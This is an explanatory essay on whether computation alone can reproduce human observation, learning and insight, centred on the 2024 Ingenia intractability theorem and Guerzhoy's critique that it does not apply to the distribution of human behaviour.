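# Whether computation alone can reproduce human observation, learning and insight

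## What does it mean to say that computing cannot reproduce human thought?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means a machine that can do the whole range of cognitive tasks that people can. Philosophers, mathematicians and engineers have argued for decades about whether a computer could ever be one. Part of the argument is about the mind. Computationalism is the view that human cognition is a form of computation, or that scientists can understand it as one, and anyone who rejects it has some reason to doubt that computers will think as people do. The rest is about engineering. A machine might match people at a task by working in a different way, and even a fully computational mind might be impractical to copy. Sceptics have looked for limits on what computers can do in mathematical logic, the theory of how hard problems are to compute, complex systems and biology.

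In September 2024, Radboud University in the Netherlands announced that a group of cognitive scientists had proved AGI out of reach for machine learning, in which a computer derives a program from examples. Computable's *Radboud Universiteit: AI wordt nooit slimmer dan mens* (2024), a Dutch trade-press article ("AI will never be smarter than people"), reports their argument that cognition, the ability to observe, learn and gain new insight, is extraordinarily hard to replicate with AI on the scale at which the brain manages it. Iris van Rooij, who led the work, gave the example of conversation, in which people draw without visible effort on a remark from fifteen minutes or a year ago, or on something explained to them half a lifetime ago. Her co-author Olivia Guest said there would never be enough computing power for machine learning to do the same. The group said that even perfect data and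 the most efficient learning methods possible would not change that.

"Never enough computing power" is a claim about the resources a computation needs, but it can easily be mistaken for a claim about the nature of machines. Telling the two apart takes a little computer science.

### Algorithms, and problems that no algorithm solves

An algorithm is an explicit step-by-step procedure for answering a question. The method of addition taught in school is one, and following it takes care but no ingenuity. In 1936 the British mathematician Alan Turing wanted to prove that no algorithm can decide, for every statement in a standard system of logic, whether it can be derived. Because the proof had to cover all algorithms, he needed to define exactly what an algorithm is.

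His account was an imaginary device, the Turing machine. It has an endless tape divided into squares, each holding a symbol or a blank, and a scanner that reads one square at a time. The machine is always in one of a finite number of states. For each combination of state and scanned symbol, a fixed table gives what to write, which way to move and which state to enter next. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Turing Machines* gives an example that adds whole numbers. Each number is written as a row of 1s, with one more 1 than the number, and a single 0 separates the two rows. To add 3 and 4, the machine starts with four 1s, a 0 and five 1s. It erases the first 1, moves right until it meets the 0 and writes a 1 there, then returns to the start and erases another 1. Eight 1s remain, which stand for 7. The table for this example has four working states.

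Turing showed that a single Turing machine can imitate every other, provided its tape carries a coded copy of the other's table. An ordinary laptop can do the same until its memory runs out. Turing also argued that any symbolic procedure a person could carry out by rote can be carried out by some Turing machine. This claim is called the Church-Turing thesis, also named after the logician Alonzo Church, who gave an equivalent analysis in the same year. It is not a theorem, because "a procedure a person could follow" is an informal notion. Most computer scientists accept it, and its support comes from several independent attempts to define that notion precisely, which all picked out the same class of problems. A problem is computable if some Turing machine solves it, given unlimited time and tape.

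According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Church-Turing Thesis* (1997), the thesis covers only methods that consist of exact instructions, but philosophers of mind often misunderstand it. A common mistake is to take it as proof that a computer can do whatever a brain does. Computationalists and their opponents disagree about whether everything the brain does consists of following exact instructions, and the thesis does not settle this.

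Some problems are not computable, however fast the computer or large its memory. The best known is the halting problem, which is to decide, for any program and input, whether the program will eventually stop. If a program H always got this right, a programmer could write a program D that reads the text of any program and uses H to find out whether that program would stop when given its own text. D would then do the opposite, looping forever if the answer is yes and stopping if it is no. If D is given its own text and stops, H must have answered that it would not. If D loops, H must have answered that it would stop. H is wrong either way, so no such program can exist. Some critics of AI hope to use Gödel's theorem to prove a similar limit on machine minds.

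### Problems that are solvable but too slow

The definition of "computable" sets no limit on time or memory. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that some computable functions may need more memory than anyone could build from all the atoms in the universe. Complexity theory, the branch of computer science that studies these requirements, measures how the number of steps grows as the input gets longer. Computer scientists call a problem tractable if that number grows no faster than a fixed power of the input's length n, such as n² or n³. If it grows like 2ⁿ, every extra symbol of input doubles the number of steps. The table compares n³ with 2ⁿ on a machine that performs a billion steps a second.

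| Input length n | n³ steps | Time | 2ⁿ steps | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1,000 | 1 microsecond | 1,024 | 1 microsecond |
| 50 | 125,000 | 0.1 milliseconds | 1.1 × 10¹⁵ | 13 days |
| 100 | 1,000,000 | 1 millisecond | 1.3 × 10³⁰ | 40 trillion years |

Forty trillion years is nearly 3,000 times the age of the universe. Better hardware helps little. If an algorithm takes 2ⁿ steps on an input of n symbols, a computer a thousand times faster can handle only about ten more symbols in the same time, whereas with n³ steps it could handle inputs ten times as long.

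The travelling salesman problem is a standard example in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computational Complexity Theory*. The task is to decide, from a list of cities and the distances between them, whether a round trip through all the cities can stay within a given budget. Trying every order for 20 cities could mean checking about 2.4 × 10¹⁸ trips. A method that Richard Bellman published in 1962 needs on the order of n² × 2ⁿ steps for n cities, or about 420 million for 20. This is far fewer, but the number of steps still grows exponentially with the number of cities.

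Finding a good trip is slow, but a computer can quickly check one by adding up the distances. Problems whose "yes" answers can be checked this quickly form the class NP. A reduction is a fast translation of any case of one problem into a case of another with the same answer, and a problem is NP-hard if every problem in NP reduces to it. A fast method for any NP-hard problem would therefore give a fast method for every problem in NP. Most computer scientists believe that no such method exists, or equivalently that P, the class of tractable problems, is smaller than NP, but nobody has proved it.

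NP-hardness is weaker evidence of practical difficulty than it sounds. It concerns how running time grows on the hardest inputs as their length increases without limit. An algorithm that needs n¹⁰⁰⁰ steps counts as tractable, but nobody could run it. One that needs 2 to the power 0.000001n steps counts as intractable, but it would be fast on inputs of millions of symbols. Programs also do well on many practical cases of satisfiability, the NP-hard problem of finding truth values that make a logical formula true, because those cases are often not the hard ones. For some NP-hard problems, a fast method finds an answer within a guaranteed distance of the best. Anyone who argues that building a mind is intractable has to show that the builder cannot avoid the difficulty by meeting only easy cases or by settling for an approximation.

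### Three meanings of "impossible"

A sceptic who calls AGI impossible may mean that logic or mathematics rules it out, as it does the program H. That kind of impossibility applies to every computer anyone could build, however large.

A computation can be mathematically possible but physically impossible. Each step takes time, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Computational Complexity Theory* suggest the Planck time, conjecturally the shortest measurable interval, as a lower limit. A machine that had taken one step per Planck time since the Big Bang would still have completed far fewer than 2²⁵⁰ steps. A computation is also physically impossible if its memory would need more atoms than exist.

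The obstacle may instead be a shortage of chips, electricity, data, money or time. The 2¹⁰⁰ steps in the table are physically possible if enough machines share the work, but they are impractical. This limit shifts as hardware improves, and a better algorithm, such as Bellman's, can shift it a long way at once.

In *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*, the paper behind the Radboud announcement, van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024) argue that machine learning could not, in any realistic amount of time, find an algorithm that behaves as people do. They accept that a human-like machine is possible in principle. Their proof assumes computationalism, which implies that at least one such algorithm exists, namely the one people themselves run. They base their claim that finding one is impractical on a result in complexity theory that they call the Ingenia Theorem.

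The headline's "never" is stronger than the claim in the paper. Van Rooij and colleagues write that any system built in the short run, which they put at the next few decades or so, is astronomically unlikely to be anything like a human mind. Their timescale is more cautious than their argument needs, because a task that takes astronomical resources would still be impractical in 2060. They use "AGI" to mean a system with the generality of human intelligence, which can apply any belief to any new problem. They give the example of a chess player who can work out why an opponent left the room angry and later use the episode in a novel. Their formal version of the task requires behaviour that resembles what people do, which is not obviously the same as being good at what people are good at.

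Computationalism is contentious, so granting it concedes a good deal. It is also easy to caricature. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Computational Theory of Mind* explains that classical computationalists think the mind literally is a computing system, so the phrase "computer metaphor" misdescribes their view. Their view requires that some abstract description of a computation be literally true of what goes on in reasoning or deciding, whether neurons or chips carry it out. They do not claim that a brain resembles a laptop or that anyone could program it, and they can allow for finite memory, parallel processes and chance.

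### What the machine would have to do

The three abilities in the Radboud announcement are too vague to test without definitions. Observation is taking in information about the world and turning it into a description the system can use, which includes deciding where to look. Learning is getting better at something, or becoming able to do something new, through experience. Insight is reaching a correct and useful idea that nobody supplied, such as a proof or a hypothesis that explains a puzzling result. Defined this way, all three are capacities that a tester can look for in a system's behavior without first settling what, if anything, it is like to be that system.

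"Computation alone" should also be read as allowing input and output. A program that receives no input cannot observe anything, but a person cut off from all sensation since birth would not learn much either. Turing's machines take in and give back symbols, whereas minds take in light on the retina and give out muscle movements. A complete computational theory would have to connect the symbols to the light and the movements, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out. So cameras, microphones, motors, books and conversation are all allowed, and the question is whether everything between input and output could be computation. Some critics hold that a living body contributes something no sensor could, which is a much stronger claim than that a mind needs input.

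Doing what people do is also different from understanding as they do. A computer simulation of a storm makes nothing wet, and some philosophers conclude that simulated thought would likewise not be thought. The comparison doesn't fit every activity equally well, since a program that simulates adding two numbers has added them. A good enough imitation of a capacity seems to be that capacity. Turing made a related proposal in 1950, which was to replace the question of whether a machine could think with the question of whether it could pass for a person in conversation.

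The best-known argument about understanding is the Chinese room, which the American philosopher John Searle published in 1980. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument* describes it and its critics' replies. Searle, who knows no Chinese, imagines himself in a room with boxes of Chinese symbols and a rulebook in English. People outside pass in questions in Chinese, and he follows the rulebook to pass back symbols that answer them correctly. He understands none of it, and a computer running the same program has nothing that he lacks, so he concludes that running a program cannot be enough for understanding. The most common reply is that Searle is only one part of a system, and that the whole system understands. He answered that he could memorise the rulebook, do everything in his head and still not know the Chinese word for hamburger. Other critics would put the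 computer in a robot with cameras and arms, so that it could connect the word with the thing. Searle did not claim that no machine can think, since he considered brains to be machines that do. Whoever is right, the thought experiment assumes a program that converses like a native speaker, so it cannot show that such a program is impossible.

### Five kinds of sceptical argument

Sceptics seldom say which limit they mean. Guerzhoy (2026), in *Taxonomizing Arguments for Language Model Skepticism*, sorted the well-known objections to language models by the computational claim each would need. Language models, the systems behind chatbots, produce text by repeatedly predicting the next piece. Most of the sorting also applies to AGI.

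The boldest objection is that human-level language is uncomputable. Michael Guerzhoy of the University of Toronto attributes this view to Ada Lovelace. In 1843 she wrote that the Analytical Engine, Charles Babbage's design for a mechanical computer, could originate nothing and do only what people knew how to order it to do. The Engine was equivalent to a Turing machine, so any limit on what it could produce would also apply to every computer since.

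Other sceptics accept that the task is computable but doubt that it is tractable. Fodor argued that human-level thought requires solving the frame problem, roughly the problem of working out which of the countless things one knows are affected when something happens. That problem is intractable in general, but Fodor did not claim that people always solve it exactly. Guerzhoy therefore reads him as suggesting that thought may be intractable, which is a conjecture and needs no proof. Guerzhoy also argues that if human minds came about by physical processes and producing a creature with human language is intractable, then either P equals NP or something exponentially unlikely happened on Earth. This argument is weaker than it looks, because intractability describes how the required computation grows with the size of the problem, and evolution had to produce only one species of one size. But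 engineers can make the same reply, since they also need only one success.

An ability might be computable and need little computing power, yet be impossible to learn from any feasible amount of data. Guerzhoy disputes the proof by van Rooij and colleagues but treats it as the prime example of this objection, and says it is precise enough for others to check. He found that surprisingly many of the other arguments also depend on learnability. Mathematicians have shown that large enough neural networks can represent a very wide range of mechanisms, so the objection that a model lacks some mechanism usually becomes a doubt about whether training would produce it. Such doubts can quickly prove wrong. In 2020 the linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller argued that completing "three plus five equals" was beyond the language model GPT-2 and any model trained purely on text, but GPT-3, released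 the same year, could do it.

In the taxonomy, "stochastic parrots", a phrase Bender and colleagues coined in 2021, labels the objection that language models cannot even represent what they would need. Guerzhoy takes the phrase as a comparison with n-gram models, which choose each word by looking at a fixed number of preceding words. No n-gram model can add two numbers of arbitrary length, because when the numbers are long enough, digits it needs fall outside that window. Whether language models resemble n-gram models is a separate question. On Guerzhoy's account, the resemblance is closest early in training and fades with more training.

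The last objections are that talk of machine language is a category error because human language is not a computational process. Bender and Koller also made an objection of this kind, arguing that a system trained only on the form of language cannot learn meaning, even in principle. They left open the possibility that a model could learn meaning if its training tied words to something else, such as pictures, or computer code together with its expected output. Guerzhoy could classify this objection but could not express it mathematically, and no theorem about step counts or data applies to it.

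## What did the 2024 intractability proof set out to show?

Van Rooij and colleagues wrote their paper for other cognitive scientists, and AGI is only part of its subject. For decades psychologists used AI programs to develop theories of human thought, until the two fields drifted apart around the turn of the millennium. The group wants to revive that use of AI. They think the AI industry is an obstacle because it treats whatever is possible in principle as practical. One of their epigraphs, from the philosopher Jerry Fodor, is "possible in principle bakes no bread". Their proof is meant to show that building even a very rough approximation of human behaviour is possible in principle but not in practice.

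### An engineer with every advantage

The argument starts from a thought experiment in which an engineer, Dr. Ingenia, wants to build a human-like AI from examples of human behaviour. Each example pairs a situation with something a person might do in it. She draws the examples from a distribution, which gives the probability of each possible pair, and uses them to produce a program.

Real engineers do this under poor conditions. Text from the internet has usually lost its context, nobody recorded exactly what prompted a person to write it, and it is often unclear where one piece of behaviour ends and the next begins. Van Rooij and colleagues spare Dr. Ingenia all of this and give her five advantages:

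- She can sample at random and without bias.
- Her data contain no errors, noise or irrelevant detail.
- She may use any method, including ones that nobody has invented yet, and she need not use machine learning at all.
- She needs only a slight chance of producing a program that is slightly more human-like than random behaviour.
- A program that meets this standard certainly exists.

The last advantage follows from computationalism, since the algorithm that people run would be one solution. There may be many others that differ from human thought but behave similarly enough.

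The advantages are meant to strengthen the result. If the task is infeasible for Dr. Ingenia, it should be at least as hard for a company with messy data and older methods. The freedom to use any method matters most for the future of AI, because the theorem would still apply to a developer who replaced neural networks with something better.

### The problem in symbols

The group had to turn Dr. Ingenia's task into a mathematical problem, which they call AI-by-Learning, before they could prove anything about it. They write each situation s as a string of n binary digits, so n measures how complicated a situation can be. A behaviour b is a string of m binary digits, and B is the set of all possible behaviours. For each situation s, B_s is the subset of behaviours that a person might display. An algorithm A takes a situation s and returns a behaviour A(s), which counts as human-like if it belongs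 to B_s.

Dr. Ingenia has to write her algorithm as a program, L_A, and her computer has room for a program of length K at most. Buying more memory only increases K. Her programming language must be able to express at least a modest class of algorithms, such as feedforward neural networks, in which signals pass in one direction from input to output. Van Rooij and colleagues think it would be reasonable to demand a language as powerful as a Turing machine, since a person with pen and paper can in principle carry out any algorithm, but their proof doesn't need this. They also let her use only programs that run in polynomial time. The difficulty therefore cannot come from slow programs, and it would remain even if all human thinking were tractable, as the tractable cognition thesis holds.

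The formal problem is then:

> Given: a whole number K and a way of sampling from a distribution D.
>
> Task: find a program L_A, of length at most K, for an algorithm A that with probability at least δ(n) satisfies
>
> Pr[A(s) ∈ B_s] ≥ |B_s| / |B| + ε(n)

The left side of the inequality is the probability that A does something human-like in a situation drawn at random from D. The fraction |B_s| / |B| is chance level, the share of all behaviours that would be acceptable. If there are four possible behaviours and people would display only one of them, chance level is 25%. For simplicity, the group assumes this share is the same in every situation. A has to beat chance by a margin of ε(n). Dr. Ingenia's samples are random, so her method may succeed on some runs and fail on others. The probability that a run succeeds is δ(n).

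Both δ(n) and ε(n) can be very small, as long as they are "non-negligible". A quantity is non-negligible if there is some fixed power d for which it stays at or above 1/nᵈ once n is large enough. Both 1/n² and 1/n¹⁰ qualify, but 1/2ⁿ shrinks too fast. If δ(n) and ε(n) were both 1/n², then for situations 1,000 digits long, Dr. Ingenia would succeed if one run in a million gave her a program that beat chance by one part in a million. However, her method must work for every distribution, which Guerzhoy (2024), in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, considers a much stronger requirement than learning from people.

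### A perfect program or a coin toss

The proof is a reduction from a problem called Perfect-vs-Chance, which has nothing to do with human behaviour. Each sample consists of a string x of n binary digits and a single digit y. There is a limit k on the size of programs, and a promise that one of two things is true:

1. Some efficient program of size at most k predicts y from x correctly every time.
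2. No program of size at most k, however slow, is correct with a probability above 1/2 + 1/2^(n^(1−γ)).

In the second case γ can be any constant between 0 and 1. (The paper calls this constant δ, but it is unrelated to δ(n).) The added term is tiny. With γ = 1/2 and n = 10,000, it is 1/2¹⁰⁰, less than one part in 10³⁰. So either some small program can predict y perfectly or none can do essentially better than tossing a coin, and the problem is to determine which is true.

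Hirahara (2022), in *NP-Hardness of Learning Programs and Partial MCSP*, proved that telling these two cases apart is NP-hard, even though they are so different. The computer scientist Ker-I Ko had raised the underlying question about three decades earlier. He had also shown that the kind of proof complexity theorists use most often could not answer it.

In the cases Hirahara constructed, the perfect program checks whether the number of 1s at certain positions in x is odd. Gaussian elimination, the standard method for solving simultaneous equations, easily finds a rule of this kind that fits the samples, but it is hard to decide whether a short program can express such a rule. In outline, the construction encrypts the answers with random functions that serve as keys. Random data cannot be compressed, so a short program can hold only a few keys. Whether it can predict y then depends on whether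 a few keys are enough to decrypt the answers, which is NP-hard to decide.

### From a learner to a contradiction

The Ingenia Theorem is that AI-by-Learning is intractable. The proof is by contradiction. If a method M could solve AI-by-Learning in polynomial time, M could be used to solve Perfect-vs-Chance.

1. Take any case of Perfect-vs-Chance. Treat each string x as a situation and the two possible values of y as the only behaviours. Set K equal to k. Chance level is now 1/2.
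2. Run M on samples from the given distribution, and call the program it produces A.
3. Test A on fresh samples and count how often it is right.
4. Repeat the second and third steps many times, and keep the program with the best score.
5. If that program beats chance by a non-negligible margin, answer that a perfect program exists. Otherwise, answer that none does.

If a perfect program exists, M has a non-negligible probability on each run of producing a program that beats chance, so with enough runs at least one success is almost certain. If no small program can noticeably beat a coin toss, M can't produce one either, and whatever it returns will almost certainly fail the test.

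The repetition takes little computing time. Suppose n is 100 and M succeeds on one run in a hundred, producing a program that is right 51% of the time. The probability that 500 runs all fail is 0.99⁵⁰⁰, or less than 1%. About 300,000 fresh samples are enough to tell 51% from 50% reliably, even with 500 programs to test. Testing them all takes about 150 million trials, which a computer can do quickly. For larger n the number of trials grows only as a power of n, so the whole procedure is tractable if M is. But Perfect-vs-Chance is NP-hard, so neither a fast method for it nor M should exist.

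The intractability result is conditional, because the last step of the proof relies on an unproved assumption. The procedure uses random samples and has a small probability of error, as does Hirahara's reduction. BPP is the class of problems that a randomised method of this kind can solve in polynomial time. The theorem is that if AI-by-Learning is tractable, then BPP contains all of NP. Nearly all complexity theorists believe that BPP does not contain all of NP, but nobody has proved this, and a proof would also show that P is smaller than NP. In their abstract, Van Rooij and colleagues write that they "formally prove" intractability, without stating the condition. Few computer scientists would reject the result for that reason, since much other work depends on a similar assumption.

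The size limit is a more interesting weakness. A rule about which positions to count takes only about n digits to write down, one for each position, so Gaussian elimination solves the cases Hirahara constructed if K is a little larger than n. The cases are hard only if the program is limited to roughly the length of a single situation or less, whereas AI developers usually build models far larger than their inputs. Hirahara notes that theorists since Leslie Valiant in 1984 have been able to prove learning hard with no such limit on the program, if they assume that certain kinds of cryptography are secure. A defender of the Ingenia Theorem could use that result instead. It requires a stronger assumption than the one about NP, but most experts accept both.

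### Fifteen minutes of conversation

An intractable problem can be easy when n is small, and van Rooij and colleagues allow that Dr. Ingenia might succeed with trivially simple situations. They expect her to fail when she scales up to situations as complicated as the ones people deal with every day. For example, they count about 10²⁷⁰ possible situations for a fifteen-minute conversation. One choice between two options each second, or 900 choices in all, would produce about that many. No data set could include more than a tiny fraction of these situations, and the universe doesn't contain enough atoms to store a list of them.

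The count shows that nobody can build a conversational machine by storing the right reply to everything, but it doesn't show that such a machine would be hard to produce by learning. There are also about 10²⁷⁰ ways to choose two numbers of up to 135 digits, yet a short program adds any pair correctly, and children learn to do it from a few dozen examples and an explanation. A huge number of situations doesn't make learning hard if they follow a pattern the learner can find. The case for intractability therefore depends on the theorem that no fast method can find the pattern in every distribution that has one.

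### Why an impressive system could still be a decoy

Van Rooij and colleagues first use their theorem to argue against the claim that AGI is inevitable, which they attribute to several AI companies. Building a human-like AI amounts to searching for one among all possible programs. They argue that anyone who says this search is bound to succeed in practice is claiming to have a procedure that reliably finds such a program in a realistic amount of time, and the theorem rules out any such procedure.

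A search can succeed without a guarantee, and many people who expect AGI would call it likely rather than inevitable. The group can address this weaker claim too because AI-by-Learning sets a low bar for success. For any fast method Dr. Ingenia picks, there are distributions on which its probability of success is smaller than any non-negligible amount, so on those she can't count on luck either. This is how the group gets from "not inevitable" to "astronomically unlikely". The step works only if human behaviour is one of the distributions on which her method fails.

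They also conclude that no existing system approximates human behaviour, even by the theorem's low standard. Every such system came from a procedure that finished within months or years or was stopped early, so none can have solved an intractable problem. They call these systems decoys, meaning that the systems look human-like but aren't. In their view, better benchmark scores don't change this, because a score measures performance on one particular data set. They write that however much a system improves, it will remain wrong in exponentially many situations.

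That last phrase sounds worse than it is. A system that behaved like a person in all but one in a million of the 10²⁷⁰ conversations would still go wrong in 10²⁶⁴ of them, yet most people would call it very human-like, and a user would rarely see an error. Saying that existing systems miss the theorem's standard claims far more, because the standard is only to do slightly better than chance. Chance here means choosing at random among all possible outputs, nearly all of which would be gibberish in a conversation. Chatbots plainly do better than that in the conversations people actually have with them.

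Van Rooij and colleagues know that their conclusion conflicts with everyday experience. They reply that systems seem human-like in casual tests but not in rigorous ones. They cite a 2023 study in which Dentella and colleagues tested language models on less common features of language and reported that the models were insensitive to the underlying meaning. They also cite Schaeffer and colleagues, who argued in the same year that abilities which seem to emerge suddenly in larger models are often products of the researcher's choice of metric. These are fair criticisms of systems that are now several generations old. But a system can make mistakes that no person would make and still perform far above chance, so these findings don't support the stronger claim. A better defence is that the theorem is about large n, and that the trouble will appear when systems face situations of full human complexity,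 though nobody can tell from the theorem alone how large n would have to be.

The prediction is also difficult to test. The group says that anyone who finds an AI very human-like has not tested it critically enough. If a system fails a demanding test, that confirms their view, but if it passes, they can say the test was not demanding enough. The prediction would be more informative if they named in advance a test that no system produced in the next few decades should pass.

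Van Rooij and colleagues argue that developers couldn't get round the theorem by building a mind in pieces, such as one system for language and another for vision, and joining them later. They give two reasons. First, abilities such as language, reasoning and perception each apply to an unlimited range of situations, unlike chess, which has a fixed board and rules, so they think the theorem covers each ability separately. Second, even if someone built all the pieces quickly, joining them would have to be intractable, because otherwise the whole could be built quickly, which the theorem rules out. This reasoning is valid, but it adds no independent evidence, because both arguments assume that the theorem applies to human cognition.

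### Building a mind and explaining one

The group writes mainly for cognitive scientists, and the theorem is part of their case against what they call "makeism", the view that building a mind is enough to explain it. Some makeists also think that nobody will understand thought until somebody has programmed it. Both versions assume that people can build a mind on a computer. Van Rooij and colleagues find that assumption in a 1957 statement by Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI. He said that machines able to think, learn and create already existed, and that in a visible future they would handle the same range of problems as the human mind. If the Ingenia Theorem applies to real minds, people cannot build a mind this way and the makeist programme cannot succeed.

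They have another objection to makeism, which doesn't depend on the theorem. Many different algorithms can sort a list, and each can run on a computer, in a brain or in a system of water pipes. Someone who sees only the sorted lists can't tell which algorithm produced them. Similarly, a machine that behaved exactly like a person would not show how people produce that behavior. This is a good reason for psychologists to be careful about treating language models as theories of the mind. The objection has no bearing on whether machines can observe, learn or have insights, because its premise is that two quite different mechanisms can have the same ability.

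They recommend instead using the mathematics of computation to examine theories. A psychologist might propose that people choose words by solving a certain problem. If that problem is intractable, people can't be solving it in full, and the theory needs revision. The group points out that their own paper takes this approach, since they reached its conclusions without building anything.

### Are scientists in the same position?

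Three years before the Ingenia Theorem, some of the same people asked a similar question about their own profession in *How hard is cognitive science?* (Rich, de Haan and colleagues, 2021). They imagined a scientist, Dr. Conjectura, who observes how a system behaves and tries to explain it. Reasoning from observations to a hypothesis that would explain them is called abduction, and it is close to what people usually mean by scientific insight.

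Dr. Conjectura also has data free of errors in measurement and interpretation, which list situations and the behaviour that followed in each. She looks for an explanation that is consistent with every entry and short enough to publish. The explanation can describe what the system does or give an algorithm for how the system does it. If she were studying how people choose between products, for example, she might assume that each person assigns a value to every option and picks one above some threshold. She would then search for values and thresholds that fit all the recorded choices.

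Rich and colleagues proved the same results for both kinds of explanation. The negative results hold for at least some of the languages she might write her explanations in.

| Limit on the length of an explanation | Some algorithm always gives the right answer | Some algorithm does so in polynomial time | She can check a proposed explanation in polynomial time |
|---|---|---|---|
| No limit | No | No | No |
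| A fixed limit | Yes | No | Yes |

Without a limit, she can keep trying longer explanations and never be able to conclude that none exists. A limit makes the search finite but not fast. Rich and colleagues note that a method that takes 2ⁿ steps on n observations would need about 10¹⁵⁰ steps for 500 observations.

Dr. Conjectura's explanation has to fit all her data, whereas the Ingenia Theorem covers programs that are only slightly better than chance, which leaves much less hope that an approximate explanation would be easier to find. The older result has the advantage of being explicitly about people. Rich and colleagues assume that scientists' minds are subject to the same computational limits as everything else, and they conclude that no general procedure for producing good explanations exists, for a scientist or anyone else.

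Yet scientists do find good explanations. The last column of the table suggests how, since a researcher who comes across one by luck or a good guess can recognise it quickly. A mind with limited computing power can therefore have insights, even though intractability prevents it from having a method that produces them every time. The proof doesn't restrict this way of working to humans, and a computer that guessed well and checked its guesses would be doing what Dr. Conjectura does.

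In *Combining Psychology with Artificial Intelligence* (2026), van Rooij and Guest made the same case to psychologists. They warned against treating AI systems as minds or as theories of the mind, and against expecting AI to automate cognitive science. Their example of prediction without explanation is tide tables, which people used to predict high water long before anyone knew that the moon's gravity caused it. A system that predicts human behaviour may likewise fail to explain it.

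On AGI they go further than the original paper and say that the sun will die before machine learning produces it. The theorem doesn't support this claim, because it gives no running time for any particular n. Elsewhere they are more careful. A draft of the article said that AI systems "cannot possibly" approximate human cognition and behaviour in any reliable way. The published version changed this to "cannot realistically" and specified a reliable, domain-general way. In a footnote to the draft, van Rooij and Guest accept that a system may predict or imitate human performance on well-circumscribed tasks. This is a considerable concession, because it means that the theorem can't be used to work out which tasks, or how many, machines will be able to do.

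They also say that nobody can automate cognitive science, because generating theories is provably intractable. Van Rooij and Guest acknowledge that the same proof makes it intractable for psychologists too. In their view, scientists can only propose theories, many of them badly wrong, and carefully work out where each one fails. They object to handing this job to a computer mostly because of the effect on science. In a news item from Radboud University, Guest warned that researchers who let AI take over their theoretical work could get stuck in existing theories, and that future scientists could lose the skill of making new ones.

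## Does the proof apply to human behaviour?

The Ingenia Theorem rules out a fast method that can learn from every distribution with a short rule behind it. Van Rooij and colleagues draw a conclusion about one distribution, which pairs the situations people face with what they do. Guerzhoy (2024) objected in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that Achieving AGI Using Machine Learning is Intractable* that nothing in the proof connects the general result to this particular distribution. *Computational Brain & Behavior*, which had published the theorem, published his rebuttal in 2026.

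### One letter, two distributions

D stands for human behaviour in the informal argument about Dr. Ingenia. In the proof, D is whatever distribution comes with the given case of Perfect-vs-Chance, and the method in the appendix must learn "regardless of the distribution".

Guerzhoy argues that the proof has a problem under either definition of D. If D is human behaviour, AI-by-Learning is a fair name for the problem, but nobody has reduced Perfect-vs-Chance to it. A method might learn human behaviour well and still fail on the encrypted rules that Hirahara constructed, so such a method could exist without contradiction. If D can be anything, the reduction works, but the problem becomes the general one of learning a function from examples, and theorists already knew that some functions are unlearnable.

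The mistake is in the order of two phrases, "for every" and "there is":

The proof shows that every fast learning method fails on some distribution, which may differ from method to method. To apply to human behaviour, it would have to show that every fast learning method fails on the distribution of human behaviour in particular.

For every key there is a lock that it does not open, but it doesn't follow that some particular door has no key.

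Special cases of a hard problem are often easy. Satisfiability is NP-hard if each clause of the formula can join three conditions with "or". If each clause joins only two, the problem is called 2-SAT, and a computer can solve it quickly even for enormous formulas. The clause "a or b" means that if a is false then b must be true, and if b is false then a must be true. A program can follow these implications between variables and check whether they lead to a contradiction. The hardness of satisfiability therefore doesn't imply that 2-SAT is hard, and human behaviour could likewise be an easy special case of a hard problem.

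The theorem sets no lower bound on the difficulty of a company's task, although van Rooij and colleagues describe it as a reliable lower bound for the real task. They reason that Dr. Ingenia has perfect data and a very low standard to meet. Those advantages do make her task easier than a company's, but she also has to succeed on every distribution, which makes it harder, while a company needs to succeed on only one. A special case can be easy even when the general problem that contains it is hard, so the difficulty of her task does not show that the company's is difficult.

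Guerzhoy also argues that the same reasoning would prove something plainly false. ImageNet is a large collection of labelled photographs that researchers use to train and test image recognition. If "the labels in ImageNet" replaces "human behaviour" in the proof, the mathematics stays the same, and the conclusion becomes that no fast method can learn to label the photographs even slightly better than chance. But in 2012 Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton trained a network whose first guess, out of 1,000 categories, was right more than 60% of the time. The proof would also rule out a program that learns to sort dark pictures from bright ones, which takes little more than averaging the pixels. Pictures are surely simpler than people, but the proof does not use that difference.

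NP-hardness is a property of an unlimited family of cases that one method must handle, so it doesn't apply to a single distribution. Any single case can be solved quickly by a method that just prints the answer. Van Rooij and colleagues assume that some program generates human behaviour. A "learning method" that ignored its data and printed that program would quickly solve AI-by-Learning for the human distribution. Nobody knows how to write this method, so it doesn't help an engineer. But if the group's assumption is right, the method exists, which contradicts their conclusion that no fast method can exist.

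### What a defender could say

The best defence of the theorem is probably that engineers don't know which distribution is the human one, so they may need a method that works on any distribution it could be. The problem then covers a family of distributions again, so complexity theory can apply to it. This family would be much smaller than the theorem's, though. Guerzhoy points out that a distribution of human chess moves has to follow the rules of chess, and that natural images have a well-studied hierarchical structure. Engineers can therefore exclude many distributions before they look at any data, and nobody has shown that the remaining ones form a hard family.

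The theorem covers only samplable distributions, meaning those from which a fast program can draw examples. Human behaviour should be one of them if human thinking is tractable, but the restriction doesn't single out people, because a fast program can also sample from coin tosses, tax tables and games between two simple chess programs. Hardness under this restriction is still a stronger result than hardness in general, since a lower bound on the number of examples may depend on situations too intricate for any fast program to generate. *Samplability makes learning easier* (Blanc, Koch and colleagues, 2025) proves that a certain class of rules takes exponentially many examples to learn if the distribution can be anything, but only a polynomial number of examples, and polynomial time, if it must be samplable. In Guerzhoy's later summary, van Rooij and colleagues proved that some samplable functions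 are unlearnable, and human behaviour need not be among them.

Van Rooij's group does not appear to have published a reply. In their 2026 article for psychologists, van Rooij and Guest still cite the theorem as the reason why making a system that approximates human cognition is intractable.

Guerzhoy does not claim to have proved the opposite, and he agrees with the group that nobody has shown AGI to be inevitable. He thinks someone could conceivably try to reduce a hard problem to learning real human behaviour, but he sees three obstacles. The proof would need a mathematical definition of "human-like". It would have to allow for the inductive bias of particular learning methods, meaning the assumptions that make a method favour some patterns over others. Anyone whose proof relied on some especially hard part of human behaviour would also have to show that this part is interesting in itself.

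### Learning a rule from 532 examples

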